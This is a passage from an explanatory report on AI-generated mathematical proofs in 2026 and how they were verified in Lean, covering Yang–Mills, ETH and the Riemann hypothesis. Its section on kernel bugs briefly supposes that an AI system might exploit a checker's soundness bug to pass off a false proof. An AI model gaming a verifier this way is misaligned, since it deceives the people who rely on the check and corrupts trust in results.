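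The committee also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work behind its construction. Lean cannot detect this kind of fault, because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the idea.

### The dispute over withholding the proof

Peter Woit, who writes the blog Not Even Wrong, was among the sharpest critics of the delay. He complained that the committee was keeping the proofs "secret for their own use" and called the first release a publicity stunt. OpenAI had announced the claims about quantum chromodynamics and the Standard Model weeks earlier, but outsiders could not examine them at all.

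The committee members reply that they wanted a policy they could apply to anyone, and that they had not expected or asked for OpenAI's claim. They see the weak theorem and the missing credit as reasons to hold such material for a short, fixed period and then publish it with an explanation of what it establishes. They compare this to preprint servers, where moderators hold papers for a few days.

The weak theorem shows that somebody had to check the statement, but not that the check had to come before release. Bastounis and colleagues could compare OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code because both were public, and they reported their findings by October. Releasing the Yang–Mills code early would have let more specialists look for the weakness, but many people might have accepted the theorem as announced before anyone found the problem. If the period before release were fixed, outsiders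 would at least know how long they had to wait.

Douglas and colleagues concede that a group should not apply a policy on delays that it set itself. They want physicists to decide the policy in an open discussion, preferably organised by a professional society, and say they will not delay any release until then. On the same day, they published everything else that OpenAI had given them, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems they knew of. Anyone can now examine the larger claims, but nobody has yet published a check of them like the one that exposed the weak theorem in the first submission.

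### The work left for experts

Lean checked the formal proof, so the committee did not have to search it for invalid steps. The rest of the review still required knowledge of the subject. Committee members had to recognise which properties distinguish Yang–Mills theory from other theories that might satisfy a looser description in order to write stronger tests, and they had to know the earlier literature to judge who deserved credit.

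In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) count specification, the problem of stating what a proof should establish, among three fatal weaknesses of automated proof. Their argument goes back to a 1979 paper with Alan Perlis, which held that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it. The Yang–Mills case supports their concern about specification but does not show that the problem is fatal, since five experts found and resolved the weakness within a month of the announcement.

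Some of this work will also be easier the next time. Once specialists agree on a formal statement, a tool such as Comparator can test later proofs against it without another long review. This could help with Yang–Mills, where the committee has already received several submissions from other researchers. Buzzard blames the longest statements on gaps in the available libraries, so statement matching should take less time in a field once people have reviewed its basic definitions and added them to Mathlib.

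Explaining the proofs is a separate job. OpenAI's picture of a stretching vortex helps readers see how the fluid breaks down, but it doesn't explain why the forces balance so precisely. For Yang–Mills, Douglas and colleagues plan to help people understand what the models produced by recruiting more experts and holding meetings, first for an extended group and eventually for the wider community.

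## Hundreds of results at once: the limits of journals and reviewers

The Yang–Mills committee needed five experts and about a month to review one result. On 6 October 2026, three weeks before that review began, OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of open problems. It did not submit them to journals, so no editor chose referees, and mathematicians had to decide for themselves what to read first.

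### What OpenAI released

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families, one family per open problem, which averages about two papers per problem. Hunt (2026), in *OpenAI Says Exponential Time Hypothesis Falls to 377 Math Results*, reports 377 results on 26 October. OpenAI added to the collection after the first day, which probably explains the higher number.

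The unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof wrote the papers. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. Nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, and an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

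Only ten results come with the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning. Outsiders can work out that the model made progress on about 9% of the problems, but they can't learn much about the other 91%. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which is the kind of result specialists checked quickly for the Jacobian conjecture. Most are general proofs, and some are very long.

### How much of it Lean had checked

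Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge, gives OpenAI's own count of 300 main results formalized in Lean, out of 719 manuscripts. The total excludes three papers, none with Lean code, that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error within two days of the release. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

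The code covers the main theorem of roughly 250 papers, about a third of the release. This count excludes about 38 results whose code does not state the main theorem, as Buzzard found on Xena. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also gives the share as about a third.

In the paper on Lech's conjecture, Lean checked only a corollary. Algebraists measure how badly a shape behaves at a point with a number called the multiplicity, which is 1 at a smooth point. Christer Lech conjectured that this number never falls when one extends the algebraic system describing the point in a certain regular way. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement, but anyone who needs the full conjecture has to check the rest of the argument by hand.

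The result on the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, is much easier to check. It proves that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below *x* differs from its predicted value by at most roughly *x^(7/8)*. The paper is 199 pages long, but a Lean user can read the nine-line Lean statement in a few minutes. The statement uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check.

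Nobody had done this matching systematically for the rest of the release. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard still found many papers on which no one had run the basic tests, but saw no reason to expect failures.

### How long the reading would take

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton named three problems from the release and "at least ten others" that mattered to him. In one of the few estimates of reading time, he expected checking and digesting all of the proofs to take months.

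If "months" means three to six, and the number of problems is 13, each problem takes a specialist one to two weeks. At that rate, one reader would need between seven and 14 years for all 372. If every result instead took five people a month, as the Yang–Mills review did, the total would be 1,860 person-months, or 155 years. Five person-months is surely too high for an average result, since the Yang–Mills material ran to 1,147 pages and the committee members presumably had other things to do that month.

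A thousand mathematicians could share the 155 years of work and finish in under two months, but very few of them can read any particular paper. Xiaolei Wu, who works in group theory, found that the release covered almost all the major open problems in the field, so the same few specialists would have to read most of those papers. They also have their own research, their teaching and the ordinary journal submissions they referee for free. The model needed only about three hours for each result, so a company could produce a second batch long before anyone had finished reading the first.

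These estimates assume that each paper can be read on its own and is reasonably well written, and often neither is true. The release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other papers from the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about it. A reader has to trust those papers or find someone to check them.

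As for the writing, Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to a favourite problem. He told Lee that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin" (quoted by theHigherGeometer, 2026, on Mastodon).

Dana Moshkovitz had a similar experience with the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem Moshkovitz had worked on for years. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can find even slightly better approximate answers than current methods do. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Moshkovitz describes irrelevant citations, unexplained appeals to earlier work and a "completely new bizarre code" at the centre of the argument. Because the paper has a Lean certificate, Moshkovitz could be fairly confident of the theorem, but could not follow the text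 without help from an AI model.

Some specialists could begin to understand the solutions faster. Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. The technique, on which he had published, replaces a geometric space with an object from the theory of dynamical systems. Knowing it shortened the reading for him, but this kind of luck does little to help other readers.

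### Reviewing the Exponential Time Hypothesis in public

On 26 October OpenAI announced the Yang–Mills result and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic published another disproof at about the same time.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) concerns a puzzle called 3SAT. Given *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true", the task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. It is the conjecture that the exponent must grow in proportion to *n*, meaning that for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(εn) steps.

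The new algorithms take about

*2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))*

steps, where *C* is a constant. To see how this behaves, ignore *C* and take logarithms to base 2. With 2¹⁶ variables (65,536), log *n* is 16 and log log *n* is 4, so the exponent is *n* × 4/4, which is no improvement. With 2²⁵⁶ variables, it is *n* × 8/16, or half of *n*. The fraction keeps shrinking towards zero, so it eventually drops below any ε and ETH is false.

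OpenAI told a group of outside computer scientists about its proof before releasing it. Their open letter, *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* (TCS is theoretical computer science), calls the result a "claimed refutation", warns colleagues that the group's names may appear in connection with the release, and invites others to take part. Apparently the group did not want readers to take their names as an endorsement. The main difference from Yang–Mills was that anyone could join in at once, because OpenAI made the manuscript and the Lean code public.

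The official review then moved slowly. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reports that the experts' judgement was still pending on 7 November, and they do not appear to have published a formal verdict since. Other people did much of the checking without waiting for one.

The Lean code proves a slightly weaker bound than the manuscript, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n* (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). The weaker bound still refutes ETH. Szeider, an outside specialist, checked the formal statement against the claim and found it correct for the weaker bound, although nobody commissioned the check (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*).

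Szeider also used the paper's own settings to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm helps. It tries every possibility until the input reaches 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (conditions), which is more than any computer could store. For algorithms like Anthropic's, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds no gain on general 3SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The disproofs therefore matter to theorists, who had used ETH to show that hundreds of other problems are hard, but do not affect working software.

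*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine et al., 2026) shows how to repair most of that work by returning to a weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. SH rules out algorithms with exponents of *n^(1−ε)* for any fixed ε above zero, such as *n^0.99*. The new algorithms have larger exponents than these when *n* is large, so SH may still be true.

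The problem of finding a closed route that visits every point of a flat network exactly once shows how the repair works. Theorists can turn a 3SAT formula of size *s* into such a network with about *s²* points, so that a route exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for finding routes would therefore give a fast method for 3SAT. Since *s* is about √*n* for a network of *n* points, ETH ruled out any method whose exponent grows more slowly than √*n*. SH rules out exponents such as *n^0.49*, which is only a slightly weaker result.

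Some finer results don't survive as well, because SH cannot detect logarithmic factors in an exponent. Still, theorists began adapting quickly. Brunner and colleagues credit another researcher, Manurangsi, with proposing an equivalent assumption one day after OpenAI's announcement.

At the end of November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that ETH is false, which they describe as elementary and self-contained (Cook 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). Lecturers could teach a proof this short. Other theorists remained cautious. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), also from November, still says that the two companies' preprints "claim to refute" ETH. No verdict has been published, so each researcher has had to decide when to treat the matter as settled.

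### Authorship and disclosure

Journals use authorship to decide who deserves credit for a paper and who has to answer for its mistakes. In 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, said AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. The preprint server arXiv took the same position that year and told authors to report any significant use of such tools.

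Mathematicians have since added their own statement, the Leiden Declaration of June 2026. It reserves credit for people, and thousands of mathematicians have signed it, as Quanta Magazine reported in November (*What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*). By then about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI. The AI companies don't follow the declaration, and their practices differ. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. Citations have become inconsistent as a result. Brunner and colleagues credit the second disproof of ETH to Anthropic, while *Monotone Local Search* credits it to Claude.

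Mazor and Pass's disclosure is more informative. They used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore possible constructions and turn sketches into proofs, but the main ideas were their own. A reader who gets stuck therefore knows whom to ask about those ideas.

Wilton objects that OpenAI's papers name no authors and that the community cannot digest the results without journal submissions. OpenAI has taken on part of an author's job by promising to fix errors quickly and keep every earlier version public. But authors also give talks, answer questions and say where an idea came from, and it is unclear who will do that for 722 papers.

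On 29 September, a week before the release, an advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models. The group warned that companies would otherwise get ahead of everyone else, and asked them to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI drew on the group's advice, but it used a private model and published prompts for only ten results. It has also promised money for workshops and conferences on AI-produced results, which could pay for some of the reading.

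### Whether a solved problem is enough

Twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected that solving them is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want, and that companies damage the subject by using famous problems as benchmarks.

William Thurston, another Fields medallist, had made a similar argument in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics, and that proofs are one way of doing that. He had learned this from his work in the 1970s, when he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which divide a space into layers. He expected other people to build on these theorems, but mathematicians advised one another to stay out of the field because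 he was leaving little for others to prove. He concluded that his papers had given them answers when they wanted understanding. In later work on three-dimensional spaces, he spent far more effort explaining his methods, and many people joined in.

OpenAI's release could have the same effect on many fields at once. Henry Bradford, another contributor to *Proofs and Prompts*, worries that bright young people will no longer see a reason to spend years learning the craft. If that happens, the next release would have even fewer readers.

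One reply is that people can use a theorem before anyone can explain it. The bound on the zeta function turns many results that depended on an unproven assumption into full theorems, and Leech and colleagues found a follow-up paper within days. Brunner and colleagues rebuilt the theory around ETH without needing to know why the algorithms work. This reply is convincing where a proof has passed a reliable check, but weaker for most of the release, where a user also risks relying on another sign error.

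Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, sees little immediate practical value in the results, but expects people to do "all sorts of new things" once they understand the ideas. On this view, most of the benefit still depends on people reading the results, unless they leave that to AI too.

AI models can do part of this work. When Moshkovitz could not find two central claims of the Unique Games proof stated clearly anywhere, OpenAI's model Astra assembled reasonable versions of them from different parts of the paper. Mazor and Pass reached their elementary proof with help from a similar model. But in each case an expert asked the questions and judged the answers. AI may shorten the one to two weeks that Wilton's estimate implies for each result, but nobody has measured by how much.

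Models have made more progress in checking proofs than in explaining them. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic took 11 days in September to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and said in November that it could do so in 30 hours. If this speedup continues, Lean code for the rest of OpenAI's papers may be available long before explanations are.

Defenders of the release can also point out that mathematicians never rewarded understanding as much as they now say. Departments and prize committees have long favoured people who solve famous problems, and Thurston himself thought that the emphasis on credit for theorems held mathematics back. The old system also didn't check everything well. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above five is the sum of three primes. The proof grew to more than 500 pages, and nobody formally verified it until November 2026.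 Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups.

The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release, saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson answers that open problems are there for anyone to solve, and that the critics have not shown how holding back would serve the public, and not just mathematicians' careers. He is right that nobody owns an open problem, but Wilton's complaint is about the work that the release leaves to others. For now, mathematicians who spend months checking and explaining a machine's proof do so mostly in their own time, and their profession gives the most credit to whoever proved the theorem first.

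## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof that was verified before anyone understood it

Long before 2026, mathematicians had to decide what to do with proofs that no person could check by hand. In the best-known cases, the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, they had a written argument from the start and waited many years for a formal proof, whereas with the Riemann hypothesis the formal proof came first.

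### The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They listed a finite number of small arrangements of regions and showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour, if one existed, would have to contain at least one. They then used a computer to confirm that such a map could not contain any of these arrangements.

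Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, an unrefereed history of how mathematicians accept proofs, notes that nobody could have done the computer's part of the 1976 proof of the four color theorem by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the proof meant letting an empirical element into mathematics. Four other mathematicians published a simpler proof in 1997, but it also used a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq.

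The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* were reportedly "99% certain" that it was right, but could not check all the computations. The journal published the main paper in 2005 with the referees' caveat. Hales had already started a project to formalise the whole proof, and his team finished in August 2014.

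Fukui's history, which runs to November 2026, records no surveyable proof of either theorem, meaning a proof that a competent person can read through and grasp as a whole. But specialists could always read the strategy of both proofs, because Appel, Haken and Hales had written it down. They used a computer to check a very long list of cases.

### What Riemann proposed

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which starts out as a simple sum:

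*ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …*

Dunn Lab's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026), an interactive introduction that the model Claude Fable 5.2 wrote, explains how Leonhard Euler turned this sum into a product with one factor for each prime number:

*ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …*

The two agree because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. The zeta function therefore carries information about how the primes are distributed.

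The sum is finite only when *s* is greater than 1, but mathematicians extend the function in a standard way to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

The further a zero of the zeta function lies to the right of 1/2, the more the number of primes below *x* can differ from its predicted value. OpenAI's October result limits the error to roughly *x^(7/8)*, which is about 32 billion when *x* is a trillion. The Riemann hypothesis lowers the limit to roughly √*x*, or about a million for the same *x*. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes this as the best possible control.

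### Seventeen million lines and no paper

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. The archive, which he had made with Claude, had 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. It proves the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

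The note did not contain the proof, and there was no paper. Fukui explains that Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and thought it would be wrong to post an enormous document that nobody could read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a newsletter issue that collects early reactions, reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many at ten minutes a page, 40 hours a week, would take about 20 years. The code was no easier to read. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that only one of the files contained any comments.

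Alpöge had spent months guiding Claude through the problem, whereas OpenAI had produced most of its October results from a single prompt each. Still, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive choice in the argument. Appel, Haken and Hales had used computers to check cases, but Claude also supplied part of the strategy, and Alpöge could not yet explain all of it.

### How people checked the proof in a day

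The checks followed the four questions about AI-written Lean code that Kevin Buzzard had posted on Xena eight days earlier. Checking that the proof used a correct formal statement of the hypothesis was much easier than it had been for Yang–Mills, because Mathlib already contained one. In Mathlib's version, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

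The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has one there that nobody deliberately chose. According to Fukui, Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early form of the statement depended on this value. If it had been zero, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes 1. Experts had therefore settled what a proof would have to show before Alpöge had one.

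Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, ran most of the remaining checks on the day of the release. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports these results, among others:

| Check | What it guards against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Broken code | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the theorems | Gaps, or a theorem smuggled in as an axiom | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
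| Compare Mathlib with the official copy | Altered definitions | Identical, byte for byte |
| Compare the theorems with the agreed statements | Proof of a different theorem | All five main theorems match |
| Run nanoda, an independent checker | A bug in Lean's own kernel | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| Run con-leche, a formally verified checker | Bugs in checkers generally | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |

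Some runs stopped early without finding a mistake in the proof. Older versions of two checkers stopped because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A third checker reached its step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the same company's AI had helped write and test the proof. But the checkers are ordinary programs, and Sutherland published the logs and a 62-gigabyte export of the proof. Anyone with a large enough computer can test that file without compiling the original code. *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking*, for example, describes a repeat of the verification on a different type of processor.

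On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export, and Lean's official kernel had accepted it.

The certificate covers the Riemann hypothesis itself. The theorems about Dirichlet L-functions use statements that came with the release, so people had to read those separately. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. In two of them, a strict inequality leaves out zeros with real part 0. Some L-functions have zeros there, so typing "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0" would have made the statement false.

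Fukui also describes a check that avoids the zeta function. Sutherland connected the theorem to formal proofs, made separately, that the hypothesis is equivalent to certain inequalities about whole numbers. In one of these, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, the sum of the divisors of *n* is never more than

*Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) × log Hₙ*,

where *Hₙ* is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. For *n* = 12 the divisors add up to 28, and the limit is about 28.3. A faulty definition of the zeta function would be unlikely to lead to this inequality.

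A manuscript by J. L. Nielsen, dated the day of the release, called the proof invalid because some conditions inside it were trivially true. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) examines this objection using a separate build of the code and an audit of the proof's dependencies. A trivially true condition would be a serious problem in the final statement, because the theorem might then claim less than it appeared to. Inside the proof it is harmless, because it gives later steps no information and Lean would reject any step that needed more.

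The same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford hurriedly posted a rival proof, a year earlier than planned. It was a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it, and Vakil updated the post to say so. Specialists could read Masullo's proof, unlike Alpöge's, but had been able to certify only Alpöge's.

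### Bugs in the kernel

People might have trusted these checks less without the work Lean's developers had done since the summer. Xena links to a post-mortem, dated 1 August 2026, of a soundness bug in Lean's kernel. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. One such proof makes it possible to prove anything, because in Lean's logic any statement follows from a contradiction. An AI system that found such a bug could use it to "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines.

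Lean users had long guarded against bugs in a checker by running several independent ones, on the assumption that they would not all share a bug. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the Lean developer Joachim Breitner reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs that year, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in the other checkers within a short time. Some users also worried that an AI agent might look for a bug instead of proving the theorem, but Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

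Extra checkers do not help if the fault lies in Lean's logic, because they all implement the same rules. Some people doubted the rules for nested inductive types, which are definitions that refer to themselves inside another structure, such as a tree defined as a list of smaller trees. Breitner thought the theory was sound but the bookkeeping was easy for programmers to get wrong. Either way, the remedy was a verified checker, a program with a proof that it never accepts a false statement.

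Breitner began with a different idea. On 30 July he asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its own steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Every Lean expression *e* stands for a set, written [*e*]. Whenever the checker simplified *e* to *e′*, it also had to prove that

*[e] = [e′]*,

and whenever it decided that *e* had type *t*, it had to prove that *[e]* was a member of *[t]*. This version coped with a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it.

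Breitner had only just created con-leche when Alpöge released the proof. Con-leche's guarantee covers the whole program in advance, so the program doesn't have to justify each step as it runs. The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, and users still have to trust their computers. But con-leche and nanoda are different programs written in different languages, and a false proof would have had to pass both of them and Lean's own kernel.

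### How the argument fits together

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two more familiar steps. The estimate concerns sums over primes. The simplest is

*G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y*,

where *n* runs over the whole numbers up to *y*, and γ is a constant, about 0.577. The factor Λ(*n*) is log *p* when *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and zero otherwise. The last two terms cancel the sum's average growth and leave its fluctuations. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, *G(y)* stays within about 0.046√*y* of a constant, which is a distance of 46 when *y* is a million.

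A zero of the zeta function with real part β adds a wave to this sum, and the wave's height grows like *y^β*. A zero to the right of 1/2 would therefore eventually cause swings much larger than √*y*. The proof rules these out in three steps:

1. **Arithmetic.** It shows that certain combinations of such sums are at most *x^(1/2 + 9ε)*, where ε can be as small as one likes. The bound holds at every point *x* of some windows, each running from a number *Y* to *Y^(3/2)*, with *Y* as large as one likes.
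2. **Analysis.** The Mellin transform, which separates waves of this kind much as a Fourier transform separates musical notes, would show any zero to the right of 1/2 as a spike. The sums combine with positive weights, so the spike cannot cancel out. A wave that large would break the upper bound, so no such zero exists.
3. **Reflection.** The zeros other than −2, −4, −6 and so on come in mirror pairs, with real parts β and 1 − β. If there are none to the right of 1/2, there are none to the left.

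Most of the difficulty is in the first step. Fukui reports that Alpöge set out to adapt a method by Sergei Stepanov from a setting where a version of the hypothesis had already been proved. According to *Bernhard Riemann* (2026), André Weil proved that version, which concerns curves over finite number systems.

Stepanov's method puts an upper bound on the number of solutions an equation has in such a system. One builds a polynomial of degree *D* that has a zero repeated *m* times at every solution, as (*x* − 2)³ has a zero repeated three times at 2. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so the equation has at most *D/m* solutions. The method works well only if *m* can be large. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros with derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative.

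In the new proof, theta lifts do a similar job. A theta lift turns one automorphic form, a highly symmetric function, into another. The proof chains many of these lifts together. Claude suggested using about √*X* lifts for a sum over primes up to *X*, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. Controlling such a chain takes a large amount of modern number theory, including Galois representations, which encode the symmetries of an equation's solutions.

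The illustrated guide also reports that two kernels had separately checked that the estimate implies the hypothesis. A mathematician can therefore study the last two steps without first understanding theta lifts.

### Making the proof shorter

On the day of the release, Terence Tao posted a list of three AI-assisted results in order of how "digested" they were. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, put them as follows:

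1. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had a human-readable proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down with no outside force.
2. Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations. The paper was technically readable and its strategy was broadly clear. They had computed an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. The paper still needed more work to become a proper, professionally written proof.
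3. The generalised Riemann hypothesis had only its enormous Lean proof.

All three came with Lean code, so Tao's order reflects how much people could understand rather than how thoroughly a computer had checked each result. Tao expected mathematicians to need some time to understand the third, but noted that they could at least talk to its human author.

Volunteers first tried to shrink the code. Jay reports that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds tools, including whole theories that Mathlib lacked. But automatically removing the parts that the final theorems did not use would have cut only about 8%, and the volunteers never got the trimmed version to compile.

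On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a much shorter proof he had made with colleagues and Claude. Sernau's team calls its version "a rewriting" in a notice quoted by *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026), a study that traces definitions and theorems through three versions of the code. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, roughly twice as many as the project on Carleson's theorem. A second edition, meant for readers, has about 300,000 lines and much more documentation. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server, while an ordinary 12-core machine can build the new version in one to two hours. Six kernels accepted the compact edition the day after its release.

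Scaling down from the 250,000 pages, Jay estimates that the compact edition would fill fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. A person could read that many, but nobody had written them yet. In a description that Fukui quotes, Sernau warns that "No mathematician has read it through". Sernau had removed most of the length within five days, but the ideas were nearly as obscure as before.

### Where the explanations stop

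Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo began a written account almost immediately, with help from Claude and AI tools from two other companies. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, published 164 pages on 21 November and 265 the next day. The account covers only the zeta function and uses the style of classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two smaller estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the upper bound to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, but it works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean code uses.

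On 2 December Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a shorter derivation. It uses inert primes, which stay prime in a larger number system. In the Gaussian integers, for example, 5 splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), but 3 and 7 are inert. Holtz takes a weighted sum over such primes and examines it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. These points soon lie far apart, but Holtz finds that they still reveal every zero that would matter. Finishing the proof requires an upper bound on an average of these values. Holtz simplifies the remaining estimate but does not derive the arithmetic bound it depends on.

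Rubinstein and Holtz both explain how the hypothesis follows from a bound on primes, but neither proves that bound in prose, so readers still have to rely on Lean for that part. Their accounts show specialists where to concentrate, which the original archive did not.

Others have started on the same work. On 24 November Anurag Sahay, Will Sawin and Lior Silberman proposed an open collaboration on Tao's blog, whose goals include a human-readable proof. Demand for an explanation is high. When the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Weil said in 1991 that he had hoped to prove the hypothesis when he was young, and later had still hoped to read and understand a proof.

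Researchers can use the theorem in the meantime. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers whose correctness depended on the generalised hypothesis, and anyone can now rely on the test without assuming the hypothesis or knowing what a theta lift is. But a mathematician who wants to apply Alpöge and Claude's method to a different problem has to understand the part that nobody has yet explained.

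### The Clay Institute's rules

The Riemann hypothesis is also one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Fukui, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a two-year wait and "general acceptance" before it awards the prize. Since Alpöge has not published a paper, the two years have presumably not begun. If a full account appeared in a journal in January 2027, the institute could not award the prize before January 2029.

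Publication and acceptance don't always go together. Grigori Perelman never submitted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture to a journal, but other mathematicians wrote long accounts that filled in the details, and in 2010 the institute awarded him the prize, which he declined. Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture appeared in his own institute's journal in 2021. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix had reported a gap in it in 2018 that they did not think a small change could repair, and the wider community has not accepted the proof.

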